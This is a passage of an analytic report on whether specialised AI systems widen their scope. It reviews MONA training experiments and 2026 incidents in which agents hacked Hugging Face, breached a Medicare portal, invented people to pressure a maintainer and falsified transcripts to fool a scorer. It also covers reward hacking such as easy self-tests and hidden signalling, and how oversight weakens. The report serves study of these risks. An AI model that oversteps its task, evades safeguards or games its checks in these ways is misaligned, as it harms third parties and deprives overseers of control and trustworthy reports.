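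All of these learners optimised for accuracy throughout. A demand forecaster at the water company could do the same. If households see its forecasts and adjust when they shower, its most accurate forecasts may be those that push everyone into the same predictable routine, even if it isn't permitted to operate any valves.

### Prices that rise without an instruction

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let simple learning programs set prices against one another in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation and updates those estimates with experience. They consistently learned to set prices above the competitive level without communicating. When one program undercut another, its rival cut prices too, then gradually returned to the high price.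 Calvano and colleagues concluded that these punishing price cuts kept prices high.

If that is right, each program had learned to influence its competitor to increase its own profit. But Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the simulation, froze the trained programs and examined the punishments separately. The high prices were robust, but the punishments deterred only price cuts that no profit-maximising program would choose. Prices stayed high because the programs never tried the cuts that would have been profitable. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that simpler software, which estimates demand and then picks the best price, can also reach high prices without learning threats. So customers may pay more even though no program has learned to control anything.

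The simulations may apply only partly to shops. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reviews studies in which the high prices disappeared when the programs experimented enough or moved from their training environment to another market. It also finds little evidence that companies widely use Q-learning to set prices.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German filling stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Because a station's decision to adopt might depend on its profits, they used adoption by the brand's headquarters to isolate the effect. In a 2020 working paper on the same market, Assad reported that adoption raised margins by 9 per cent, but only at stations with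 competitors. Where two stations shared a market, margins did not change if one adopted and rose by 28 per cent if both did, so a margin of 10 cents a litre would become 12.8 cents.

If the software had only been better at judging demand, a station without competitors should have gained too. The pattern suggests that the programs weakened competition, but it doesn't show whether they learned to use threats, failed to try lower prices or followed a rule that a person had written. The programs did only their assigned task of setting a price, so a list of their permissions would have looked the same before and after prices rose.

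### Rewarding only the next step

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way of training that removes the reward for many wider means. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, note that ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with everything that follows from it. If *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is the discount rate, the first action aims at

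*r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a long plan can earn its reward at the end even if no person understood it. Under MONA (*myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*), the first action is trained to maximise only *r*₁ + *A*₁, where *r*₁ is the immediate reward and *A*₁ is an overseer's judgement, made before anyone sees the outcome, of how useful the action looks for the future. The system can still learn to take steps that help later, but only ones whose value the overseer can see in advance.

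In the earlier example, connecting the neighbour's valve loses 30 points once and pays off only over the following weeks, so a controller that plans for a year connects it. A controller trained with MONA connects it only if an engineer's approval is worth more than 30 points. This returns the decision to the engineer, which helps if the danger comes from the controller's planning, but not if the danger is that engineers keep approving sensible extensions.

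Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests that its poor programs could pass. With MONA, it earned a lower score in training, but separate tests showed that its programs were better.

In another experiment, a model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from its own summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary. For example, it described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA version scored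 about as well as possible without using nationality.

The third setting was a small grid in which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes, but the MONA agent didn't. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) confirms this contrast, but a version of MONA that learned its approval signal, instead of receiving a perfect one, was less capable than the original.

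MONA's protection depends on the overseer not judging actions by their results. When the researchers replaced the overseer's approval with a reward based on how the loan task turned out after a frozen copy of the model finished it, the model went back to signalling nationality. Krueger and colleagues' experiments suggest a related weakness, which is that long-term outcomes could still affect which model is kept, for example if a company trained every controller with MONA and then chose whichever version had the best record after a year.

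MONA also has drawbacks. A system trained this way should earn less measured reward almost by definition, and it would probably never learn a move like AlphaGo's 37th in its second game against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a mistake. MONA can't stop cheating that takes a single step, such as flattering a user. It also removes only the incentive that comes from this part of training, so a model that had acquired harmful tendencies elsewhere might still act on them. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for present systems, for which they prefer better monitoring. A water company might reasonably accept a less inventive controller, since it has little need for surprising pumping schedules.

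### What a decisive study would need

These studies show that a system can learn a different goal from the intended one, that bad behaviour sometimes spreads, and that systems trained on narrow tasks find methods nobody planned. None of them follows one specialised system through a long deployment, so they don't show whether a system that does one job well for years will widen its scope, or how fast. Most are simulations, or training runs that researchers ended after a few dozen steps, and the petrol station study covers prices but not the internal workings of the software.

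A study of that question could install the same controller in many districts and let each one operate some valves outside its task. Half of the controllers would keep learning and half would stay fixed. Researchers would record every use of an outside valve and, separately, every time people extended a controller's scope. After two years they would shut the connecting mains, tell the controllers that the outside valves no longer affect their districts, and let the learning ones adapt.

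The study would have to be large. If one controller in 50 tended to expand, a trial with 20 would have a 67 per cent chance of containing none of them, and about 150 would be needed for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. A simulation would be cheaper, but it would contain only the opportunities to expand that its designers thought to include.

If people granted the controllers more and more extensions but the controllers' own use of outside valves did not grow, the danger would come mainly from the people. If the learning controllers used more outside valves but stopped after the mains closed, they would be using wider means to pursue local goals, and limits on access or a charge for each valve should be enough. If they kept acquiring valves that could no longer do anything for the hill, even after they had time to learn this, training on a narrow task would have produced a wider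 goal.

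## Do AI agents go beyond the task they are given?

In 2026 several AI companies, a British government institute and some ordinary users reported that AI agents had done things outside their assigned tasks. Most of these agents ran for a few hours or days, so the reports can't replace a long study of pressure controllers. But the reports show what agents did when their task was hard and they could widen their scope.

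### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The best-documented case took place in July, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of text, called a flag, as proof. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access, and had no authorised way to contact the others. OpenAI had turned off safeguards that it uses in its products to measure the models' full abilities.

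OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents stuck on test exercises found a way to leave one another messages in an internal service that supplied software, and reached the internet through the same service. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for material about the test. In a longer technical report, OpenAI adds that they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July, agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

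Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the events up to 13 July in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents on the message board exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

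OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and only a small minority found the board (6 per cent, if there were 20,000). But 533 agents were active on the board as the attack grew, and over 90 per cent of them quickly took part. An average rate per agent would hide how readily agents on the board went along with the others, because it treats each agent's behaviour as independent of the rest.

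Agents were much more likely to discuss difficult exercises on the board. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and the test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent can't be solved in the intended way. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the exercises discussed, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other exercise. OpenAI also found that agents with a larger reasoning budget were more likely to join the board.

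The agents had written instructions to use only the specified weakness and a warning that any other approach would fail, so a lack of limits can't explain this case.

### Wider means or a wider goal?

Investigators can read the reasoning that agents of this kind write out before they act. Within hours, the agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the exercises. However, some had read a published description of the test and expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flags. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents gained nothing from days of extra effort.

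The agents seem to have widened their scope to reach a narrow goal. Each was trying to pass one exercise, and control over other people's computers seemed useful for that. This also shows that an agent's scope can be hard to predict from its task, because these agents widened theirs in response to an obstacle that didn't exist.

Some of the behaviour fits this account less well. Agents risked ruining their own exercises by running experiments for the group, and one agent noted in its reasoning that it had drifted from its task into work for the "swarm". OpenAI lists agents adopting goals from one another as a cause of the incident. In one of its examples, an agent paused after noting in its reasoning that nobody had authorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

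That does not necessarily mean the agents had a new, shared goal. Agents recruiting volunteers often looked for those with little budget left, or told them that their scores were already lost, so the volunteers had little to lose. OpenAI also trains its models to cooperate with other agents on some tasks, and suspects that this habit carried over to agents that were supposed to work alone. Neither explanation requires a lasting goal of gaining control.

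The outside investigation had several limits. The researchers had six days at OpenAI, could examine only the dates OpenAI set, and couldn't run the main model themselves. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, another of the models involved, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and they caught it making errors. At least 96 of the transcripts contained false entries that agents had inserted while testing ways to deceive the scorer. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

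### Other security tests

Between 25 and 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a security exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

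The rate varied greatly by model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 9 of the 10 runs, or 21 per cent of the 43 it made. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other one, or 3 per cent of its 35. The remaining five models did nothing of the kind in 44 runs between them, but that isn't strong evidence that they never would. Even if each of those runs had carried a 5 per cent risk, there would have been about a one in ten chance that all 44 went as intended.

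The runs weren't fully independent either. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions also came from a single sustained effort by one agent.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It hadn't told them to leave real people alone, because it had assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need to be told. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. In others, agents could have solved the exercise by permitted means but still overstepped. The institute also can't say when, or to what extent, the agents reasoned as if the targets were real rather than part of the exercise.

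The Hindustan Times summarises four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September. In each, testers had mistakenly connected the model to the internet. One model reached a real business whose name resembled its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Another uploaded a malicious software package that real systems then installed. A third attacked unrelated accounts before stopping. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, failed, and then read a stranger's personal information.

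The last case supports one of OpenAI's own conclusions, that agents need a safe way to give up. A person who finds an exercise impossible can report it and go home, but an agent that gets no reward for stopping, or has no way to stop, is left to try other approaches, which may go beyond its task.

### Ordinary tasks

An AI agent has also overstepped during a research task, so a water company can't easily dismiss the whole record as the result of asking software to break into things. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine on 18 June, as part of an internal evaluation, when a statistics website run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, refused some of its requests. The agent got round the refusal, read files that weren't public and wrote files to an internal server.

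Australia's government learned of this on 10 September and announced it two weeks later. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the website holds totals and no individual medical records. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent had seen patient records. The damage was therefore small, but a research assistant might routinely do the same task, and a refusal was all that prompted the intrusion.

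OpenAI's technical report describes an even more mundane example from training. On a practice social media site, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent explored its computer, found that its browser had far more authority than the task required, and used this to change the time directly. It received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. OpenAI found that this kind of probing increased over one of the training runs behind the main Hugging Face model.

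Reports from users are rarer and harder to check. The news agency Anadolu reports that an Australian man asked an agent to get him into a popular Pilates class. The agent reportedly broke into the gym's booking system, reserved a place further ahead than the rules allowed and cancelled another customer's booking to move him up the waiting list.

In another case, the user widened the agent's scope himself. Mint (2026) reports that Muse, an agent made by Meta, accepted a $600 offer for a technology reviewer's keyboard and sent the buyer his pickup address. The reviewer had expected it to ask first, but he had chosen "Always" when it requested permission. Meta said the agent had respected its privacy controls, and promised to make the permission question clearer. This is the only one of these cases in which a single click by a person accounted for all of the widening, and it is the most similar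 to the example of the engineer who connects one more valve.

In two other incidents, the agent's behaviour had no obvious use for its task. In December 2025, according to the Hindustan Times, researchers working with ROME, a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, noted that it had tried to use computing power to mine cryptocurrency. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that after a reset cleared its working memory, an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing emails to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions.

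Both could be early signs of a wider goal, since computing power and information are useful for almost any purpose. But a model's training text also includes many examples of people mining cryptocurrency on machines they control, and the model may reproduce that pattern without any plan for the money. Telling these explanations apart would require seeing whether the agent kept trying, or did anything with what it gained.

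### How often it happens

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), the most careful collection so far, contains 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. It scores each case for overreach (how far beyond its intended scope the agent knowingly went) and deception. Twenty-five cases involved some of both. In five, the agent's concealment might have worked even if the user had looked more closely. No agent disabled a monitoring system or erased its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases.

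The collection doesn't show how often such cases occur, because it doesn't count the tasks on which nothing happened. It is also very selective. METR chose 18 cases from its own tests as the most interesting of more than 100 successful attempts at cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic, which may reflect how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models behave. Companies supplied the last two anonymously. METR thinks that most of the publicly documented cases happened during real use, which makes them particularly relevant to companies that deploy agents.

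*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looks for incidents in public posts, because behaviour in tests may not occur outside them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the British organisation behind that work, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, up from a previous peak of 10.5 a day in March. News of the Hugging Face attack broke during those 30 days, so people may have been readier to post about strange behaviour. More people were probably using agents too, so incidents per user could easily have fallen despite the 8 per cent rise in reports.

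After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tampers with infrastructure outside its exercise. In preliminary results, running the model with the software and standing instructions from OpenAI's coding product, including an instruction to stay within bounds, could cut the rate by more than 99%. This supports the view that much of the danger comes from how people set systems up. However, the result favours OpenAI's own products, and the company gives the ratio without the underlying rates.

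Even a hundredfold reduction in overstepping can leave many incidents when a company runs enough agents. Suppose an agent with no such protection oversteps in 5 per cent of its tasks. Protection would cut the rate to 0.05 per cent, but a company that runs 10,000 tasks a day would still have five incidents a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the agents have access to. Five wrong hotel bookings a day would be a nuisance, but five unauthorised valve movements a day would quickly lead the company to stop using the agents, if anyone noticed the movements.

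### Rival readings of the same events

Stuart Russell, whose coffee-fetching robot illustrated the off-switch problem, told a Hindustan Times conference that "significant loss of control events" were already happening. He pointed out that the agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computers and broken into another company. He thinks the same could happen in financial markets.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard Kennedy School, was struck that the behaviour recurred. He told Anadolu that some people had dismissed the Hugging Face attack as a publicity stunt, but other testers then found similar behaviour. He doesn't think the agents mean any harm, and compares them to a genie that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted.

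John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, accepts that agents pursue objectives in unintended ways. But he told Anadolu that the feared scenario, in which AI improves so quickly that people lose control of it, hasn't happened. He also suspects that AI companies are advertising their products' power, since stories of dangerous agents attract investors and may lead to rules that suit large companies.

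Companies do have that motive, but it explains only some of the reports. AISI has no product to sell, and the Australian case embarrassed OpenAI. The repetition that impresses Schneier is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the security incidents came from similar tests with reduced safeguards. They show that the behaviour recurs under those conditions. The Medicare portal case is better evidence that it can also occur during a routine task.

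In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argues that AI agents go beyond their tasks because of how they are designed. A language model proposes a step, a program carries it out and reports the result, and the cycle repeats for days without supervision. He argues that language models produce plausible text, and a plan can be plausible while breaking every norm a junior engineer would take for granted. He therefore considers it dangerous to give such a system hacking tools. He says other powerful systems don't cause this trouble, such as Tesla's self-driving software, the protein-folding program AlphaFold and Cicero, Meta's program for playing the board game Diplomacy.

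The transcripts complicate Newport's diagnosis. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often described the attack as out of scope and unethical in their reasoning before they joined it, so the models could state the norm. Newport might reply that a sentence about ethics is only more plausible text, and that the next sentence need not follow from it. That would strengthen his practical advice. But it means that an operator who asks an agent whether it understands its limits learns little about whether it will keep to them.

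Newport's contrast between these agents and specialised systems matters more for the water company. A purpose-built regulator is closer to AlphaFold than to the agents in these incidents, and nothing in the 2026 record suggests that it would invent a colleague or break into a neighbour's computer. But if the company buys a general-purpose model because it is cheaper, and lets it plan and act for days, it has the kind of system Newport warns about, even if the model's only task is to regulate pressure. His explanation also doesn't rule out people widening a specialised system's scope themselves, as Boeing's engineers did when they extended MCAS, which did not use a language model.

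Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have partly changed their minds. The Indian Express reports that they now accept that companies have neglected basic controls more than they expected, and that agents have become better at exploiting weak controls. This bears on their earlier argument that poor control would be unprofitable. They still don't think people are losing control of AI, because the agents were working on tasks people had given them, people could intervene, and there is little sign of persistent goals. They want companies to be liable for the harm their agents do.

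The newspaper suggests that a stronger claim would need evidence that agents pursue their own goals, resist attempts to stop them or repeatedly break through controls meant to contain them. There is some evidence of agents repeatedly breaking through controls. On 5 and 6 July, after an outage, OpenAI blocked the routes that agents had used and withdrew their shared login. By 8 July, agents had found another route to the internet and rebuilt their message board. OpenAI wasn't making a determined attempt to contain the agents, because its security leaders didn't know the significance of the board at the time. But the episode shows that closing one route may protect an operator for only a few days.

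The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places the incidents at Level 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Other definitions give different results. Almost every case meets the U.S. Senate bill's test of operating beyond the intended scope, but none meets the test of having no clear path to regaining control, because people could stop the agents in each case once they knew what was happening.

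### How close this comes to slow widening

Most of these systems fit the definition of a specialised system because each had one bounded task. They differ from the water controller mainly in how long they worked and who widened their scope.

| Case | Task | Who widened the scope | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Security exercise | The agents | Days, after two months of related activity |
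| AISI's tests | Security exercise | The agents, using internet access the testers had granted | Up to four days |
| Medicare portal | Finding public statistics | The agent | One task |
| Pilates class | Making a booking | The agent | One task |
| Muse | Selling a keyboard | The user, with one setting | One sale |

The table includes no agent that did a job well for years while its scope grew. In most of the cases, the agents overstepped because the assigned method had failed, whereas the water controller expands its scope while it succeeds. The cases therefore give little evidence about whether success also leads to expansion, or about the loss of staff and skills that makes a system hard to withdraw.

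The case in the first row comes closest to gradual growth. OpenAI traced the activity back to 8 May, when an agent with an ordinary spreadsheet task couldn't open some linked documents and tried to reach them through the internal software service. It failed, but left a file there. On 12 May another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and began to reply. By 26 May agents were reaching the internet, and on 26 June they gained administrator rights over the service. The attack on Hugging Face came two weeks later.

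OpenAI had given the agents a shared login to the service so that they could install software, and they needed only this login for their first message board. Each agent had its own task, and none worked for the whole period from May to July. The notes, shared tools and stolen passwords remained after the tasks ended, and training strengthened the habits that had produced them.

That is a problem for Drexler's proposal to rely on bounded tasks, because access built up in the agents' environment, where later agents with different tasks could use it. AISI saw the same thing over a few days, when agents reused the accounts of earlier ones. If the water company replaced its controller with a new agent each day, one agent might still leave the next a working login to the neighbour's valves. Clearing everything between tasks would prevent this, but it would also delete records that the next agent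 legitimately needs.

### A record that would settle more

To find out whether agents widen their scope in ordinary work, researchers would have to follow many of them through the same job for a year or more. METR's cases are a start, but researchers would also need to record uneventful tasks to calculate how often this happens and whether it becomes more common over time. They would need to record every use of something outside the original assignment, whether or not it caused harm, and whether the agent took the access, a person granted it, or an earlier agent left it open.

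Researchers would need to study many tasks to detect a change in how often agents overreach, because overreach is probably rare in normal use. If agents overstepped in 1 of every 1,000 tasks during their first three months and in 2 of every 1,000 a year later, researchers would need roughly 24,000 tasks in each period, or about 260 a day, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the doubling. A large company's customer service agents could easily handle that many, but water companies would have to pool their records because a single water controller would carry out too few tasks.

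Researchers couldn't rely only on the agents' own transcripts, since the agents in the July attack learned to falsify theirs. Independent logs kept by the valves, databases and email servers that the agents use would be safer. Researchers would also need to vary the difficulty of the tasks to see whether agents overstep only when the permitted route fails. If so, companies could prevent most cases by removing impossible tasks and rewarding agents for reporting that they are stuck. If the rate of overstepping also rises among agents whose work is going well, the water company's story becomes much more plausible.

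Companies hold nearly all of this information. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to establish, after each serious incident, which safeguards were active, whether agents tried to deceive people and whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour. METR's experience shows how hard it is to get that access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and some confidential information. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it hard to shut down. Any company could withdraw from the exercise without the public finding out. If a long-term record were kept on the same terms, the companies with the worst results could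 withdraw from it.

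## Do people notice a gradual widening, and can they reverse it?

Companies that run AI agents already hold some of the records a long-term study would need, because they can see how often people let an agent act without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports this for Claude Code, the company's agent for writing and running software. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could switch on automatic approval for a whole session. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 per cent of sessions, and the share rose gradually to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions.

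Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with about 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people move from approving every step to letting the agent work and intervening when something goes wrong. On this reading, the rise in automatic approval doesn't mean that people have stopped paying attention.

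Both trends have other explanations, some of which the company mentions. Users may be changing a default setting they never liked, and experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction. People who dislike the product presumably also stop using it before their 750th session.

The most common reason for interrupting the agent was to supply missing context or a correction (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). These reasons mostly concern the current task. A water company's dispatcher who corrects the pressure on the hill every day is paying attention to the controller, but may never ask why it also sets household tariffs.

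### What an approval is worth

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone proves little. The company also paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks, and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Bainbridge's operators also had trouble staying attentive to displays on which almost nothing happened.

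The testers worked in a practice environment, where they had less to lose than in their own projects, so real users may do better. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing manual approval with an automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. It made that check the default for new sessions on several plans. The change makes individual commands safer if the comparison holds outside the experiment, but it also moves one more decision from people to a machine.

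Users were less ready to approve whole plans than separate steps, and rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented. They may reject plans for being unhelpful, which is easier to judge than danger, but the contrast suggests that people examine a whole proposal more closely than its steps.

Many users had stopped looking at the steps anyway. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written at least one standing rule that let certain commands run without a permission request, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Such a rule stays in force until someone deletes it. The reviewer whose Muse agent sold his keyboard had granted a similar permission and, according to Mint, realised this only afterwards. He had a reason to check, because a stranger had his address. If the agent had done only what he wanted, he might never have looked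 at the setting.

### When people review less because there is more to review

Programmers usually check each other's changes before adding them to a product. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company asked staff to use AI to double their output within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to these checks at the company, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

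The company reached its target in the tenth month. Each active developer proposed 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. More people were also contributing, so the total number of changes grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to handle.

The share of changes that at least one other person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share that human reviewers commented on fell from 39 to 21 per cent, while the share they approved without comment stayed at about half. The share covered by AI reviewers rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The total number of changes also grew. For every 100 changes made in the early months, 310 were made in a later period of the same length, and the number with no human reviewer rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

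Quality did not visibly suffer. The company accepted about the same proportion of changes, and the share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly. He and colleagues regard this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss many defects and do not capture how hard the code will be to maintain. Perhaps the human reviews had never caught much, or the faults take longer to appear.

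This is probably the closest documented parallel to the water network. Within months, AI systems took over a growing share of a decision. The results looked good, and the company's measure of success counted the extra output but not the change in who was checking it. However, the evidence comes from only one company, which was unusually keen on AI, and the researchers describe the review trends without claiming to have isolated their cause.

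Review is thinner at some other organisations too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations. People typically reviewed changes with traces of AI authorship less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for much of it. However, human reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on code with no trace of AI.

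Reviewers notice the extra work. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8 per cent reported that more changes needed review since AI-written changes had become common. Reviewers probably find it harder to notice that they now read each change less carefully.

### How long it took to notice

A simpler question is how quickly an operator learns that its agents have gone beyond their task, and the incidents of 2026 provide dates that help answer it.

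| Case | Activity began | Operator noticed | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British security tests | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | Up to 55 days |

AISI stopped all its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the first alert, but by then the agents had been acting outside their task for up to three days. AISI was not monitoring the test itself as it ran, and the alert came from general security monitoring, which flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from.

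The nine-day figure for Hugging Face depends on when the count starts. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. But the activity that led to the attack began on 8 May, 73 days before that conclusion, and OpenAI's staff had found the agents' message board in early July without recognising what it meant.

OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion while reviewing what Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes as billions of evaluation and training runs, and told the Australian government 29 days later. It emailed on 10 September, 84 days after the first access on 18 June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and they read it the following afternoon. They confirmed the fault and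 took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the intrusion on 19 September, according to Information Age.

The delay was shortest where the team that noticed the activity could also stop it, and longest where the affected agency depended on an email from someone else, though three cases can't establish a rule. In all three, the activity also left a trace that an investigator could recognise as evidence of something forbidden. But if the water company's engineers approve every extension of the system's scope, the valves receive only authorised commands and an alarm has nothing to detect.

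### Robodebt

People can notice a problem without correcting it. The Australian agency that received OpenAI's email had learned this when it was still called the Department of Human Services, from a much simpler system that contained no AI and that the public came to call Robodebt. A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported on the system in July 2023.

The department had long compared the income that welfare recipients declared with their tax records. When the two differed, an officer would usually investigate, for example by asking an employer for payslips. Under a scheme that began as a pilot in 2015, software contacted the recipients and left them to explain the difference. If they didn't supply records, the software spread their annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

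Suppose a woman earned $26,000 between July and December, the first half of the Australian tax year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits from January. The software would assume that she had earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year, including the 13 when she earned nothing, and demand some of her benefits back.

Removing the officers allowed the department to increase these checks from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week by late 2016. A judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

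In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised that averaging income in this way would not be consistent with the law. From March 2017 a member of the appeals tribunal, Terry Carney, ruled against such debts. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level and the department did not appeal, so his rulings affected only the people who had brought the cases. The royal commission found that officials misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose office examined the scheme in 2017. In 2018 a law firm reached the same conclusion as the government's lawyers, but the department that had asked for the advice left it as a draft.

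The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, about five years after the first legal advice and more than four years after the pilot. In May 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million.

Welfare recipients noticed Robodebt at once, and many complained. The people with the power to stop the scheme delayed, partly because the federal budget already counted on the money. Going back was technically easy, since the welfare system kept working without the averaging. The water company has no reason to hide anything and gets hardly any complaints, but it can't easily go back. A widening that keeps customers happy could therefore go unexamined for longer than Robodebt did.

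### Warning signs in the system

Since complaints may come late or never, some researchers look for earlier signs. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, apply a method that intelligence agencies use to recognise an approaching threat. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, they propose seven indicators:

- scheming, or covertly pursuing a misaligned goal while appearing aligned
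- manipulation, such as exploiting vulnerable users
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour, meaning actions to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement
- unauthorised acquisition of resources, including permissions
- goal misgeneralisation
- model and behaviour drift, a gradual loss of alignment over repeated deployments

They combine these with warning levels from 0 to 5. The world is at Level 1 when signs appear only in research, and at Level 2 when isolated incidents occur in real use. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, with measurable harm, strategic concealment or at least three indicators in a single case. At Level 5, the means of control no longer work.

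In the water network, the indicator for unauthorised resources would have fired if the controller had reached the neighbour's valves through a badly configured login. The indicator for goal misgeneralisation might also have fired, but only if someone had closed the main between the districts and seen the controller carry on anyway. If the engineers connected the valves themselves, none of the seven indicators would fire, even in the winter when nobody can run the network by hand. The drift indicator wouldn't fire because it refers to changes in the AI system, and a controller with fixed rules doesn't change.

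Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually as AI models gain influence over social and economic life and over decisions, so it is odd that none of their indicators measures how much influence people have handed over. This is probably because their definition of loss of control requires a system to first diverge from its authorised constraints.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on theories in psychology and criminology that attribute harmful conduct to a combination of motivation, capability and weak control. The researchers test AI models on 29 tasks covering 13 aspects of behaviour, such as power-seeking, hacking ability and deception. They multiply the scores for the three factors, so the result is high only if all three are high.

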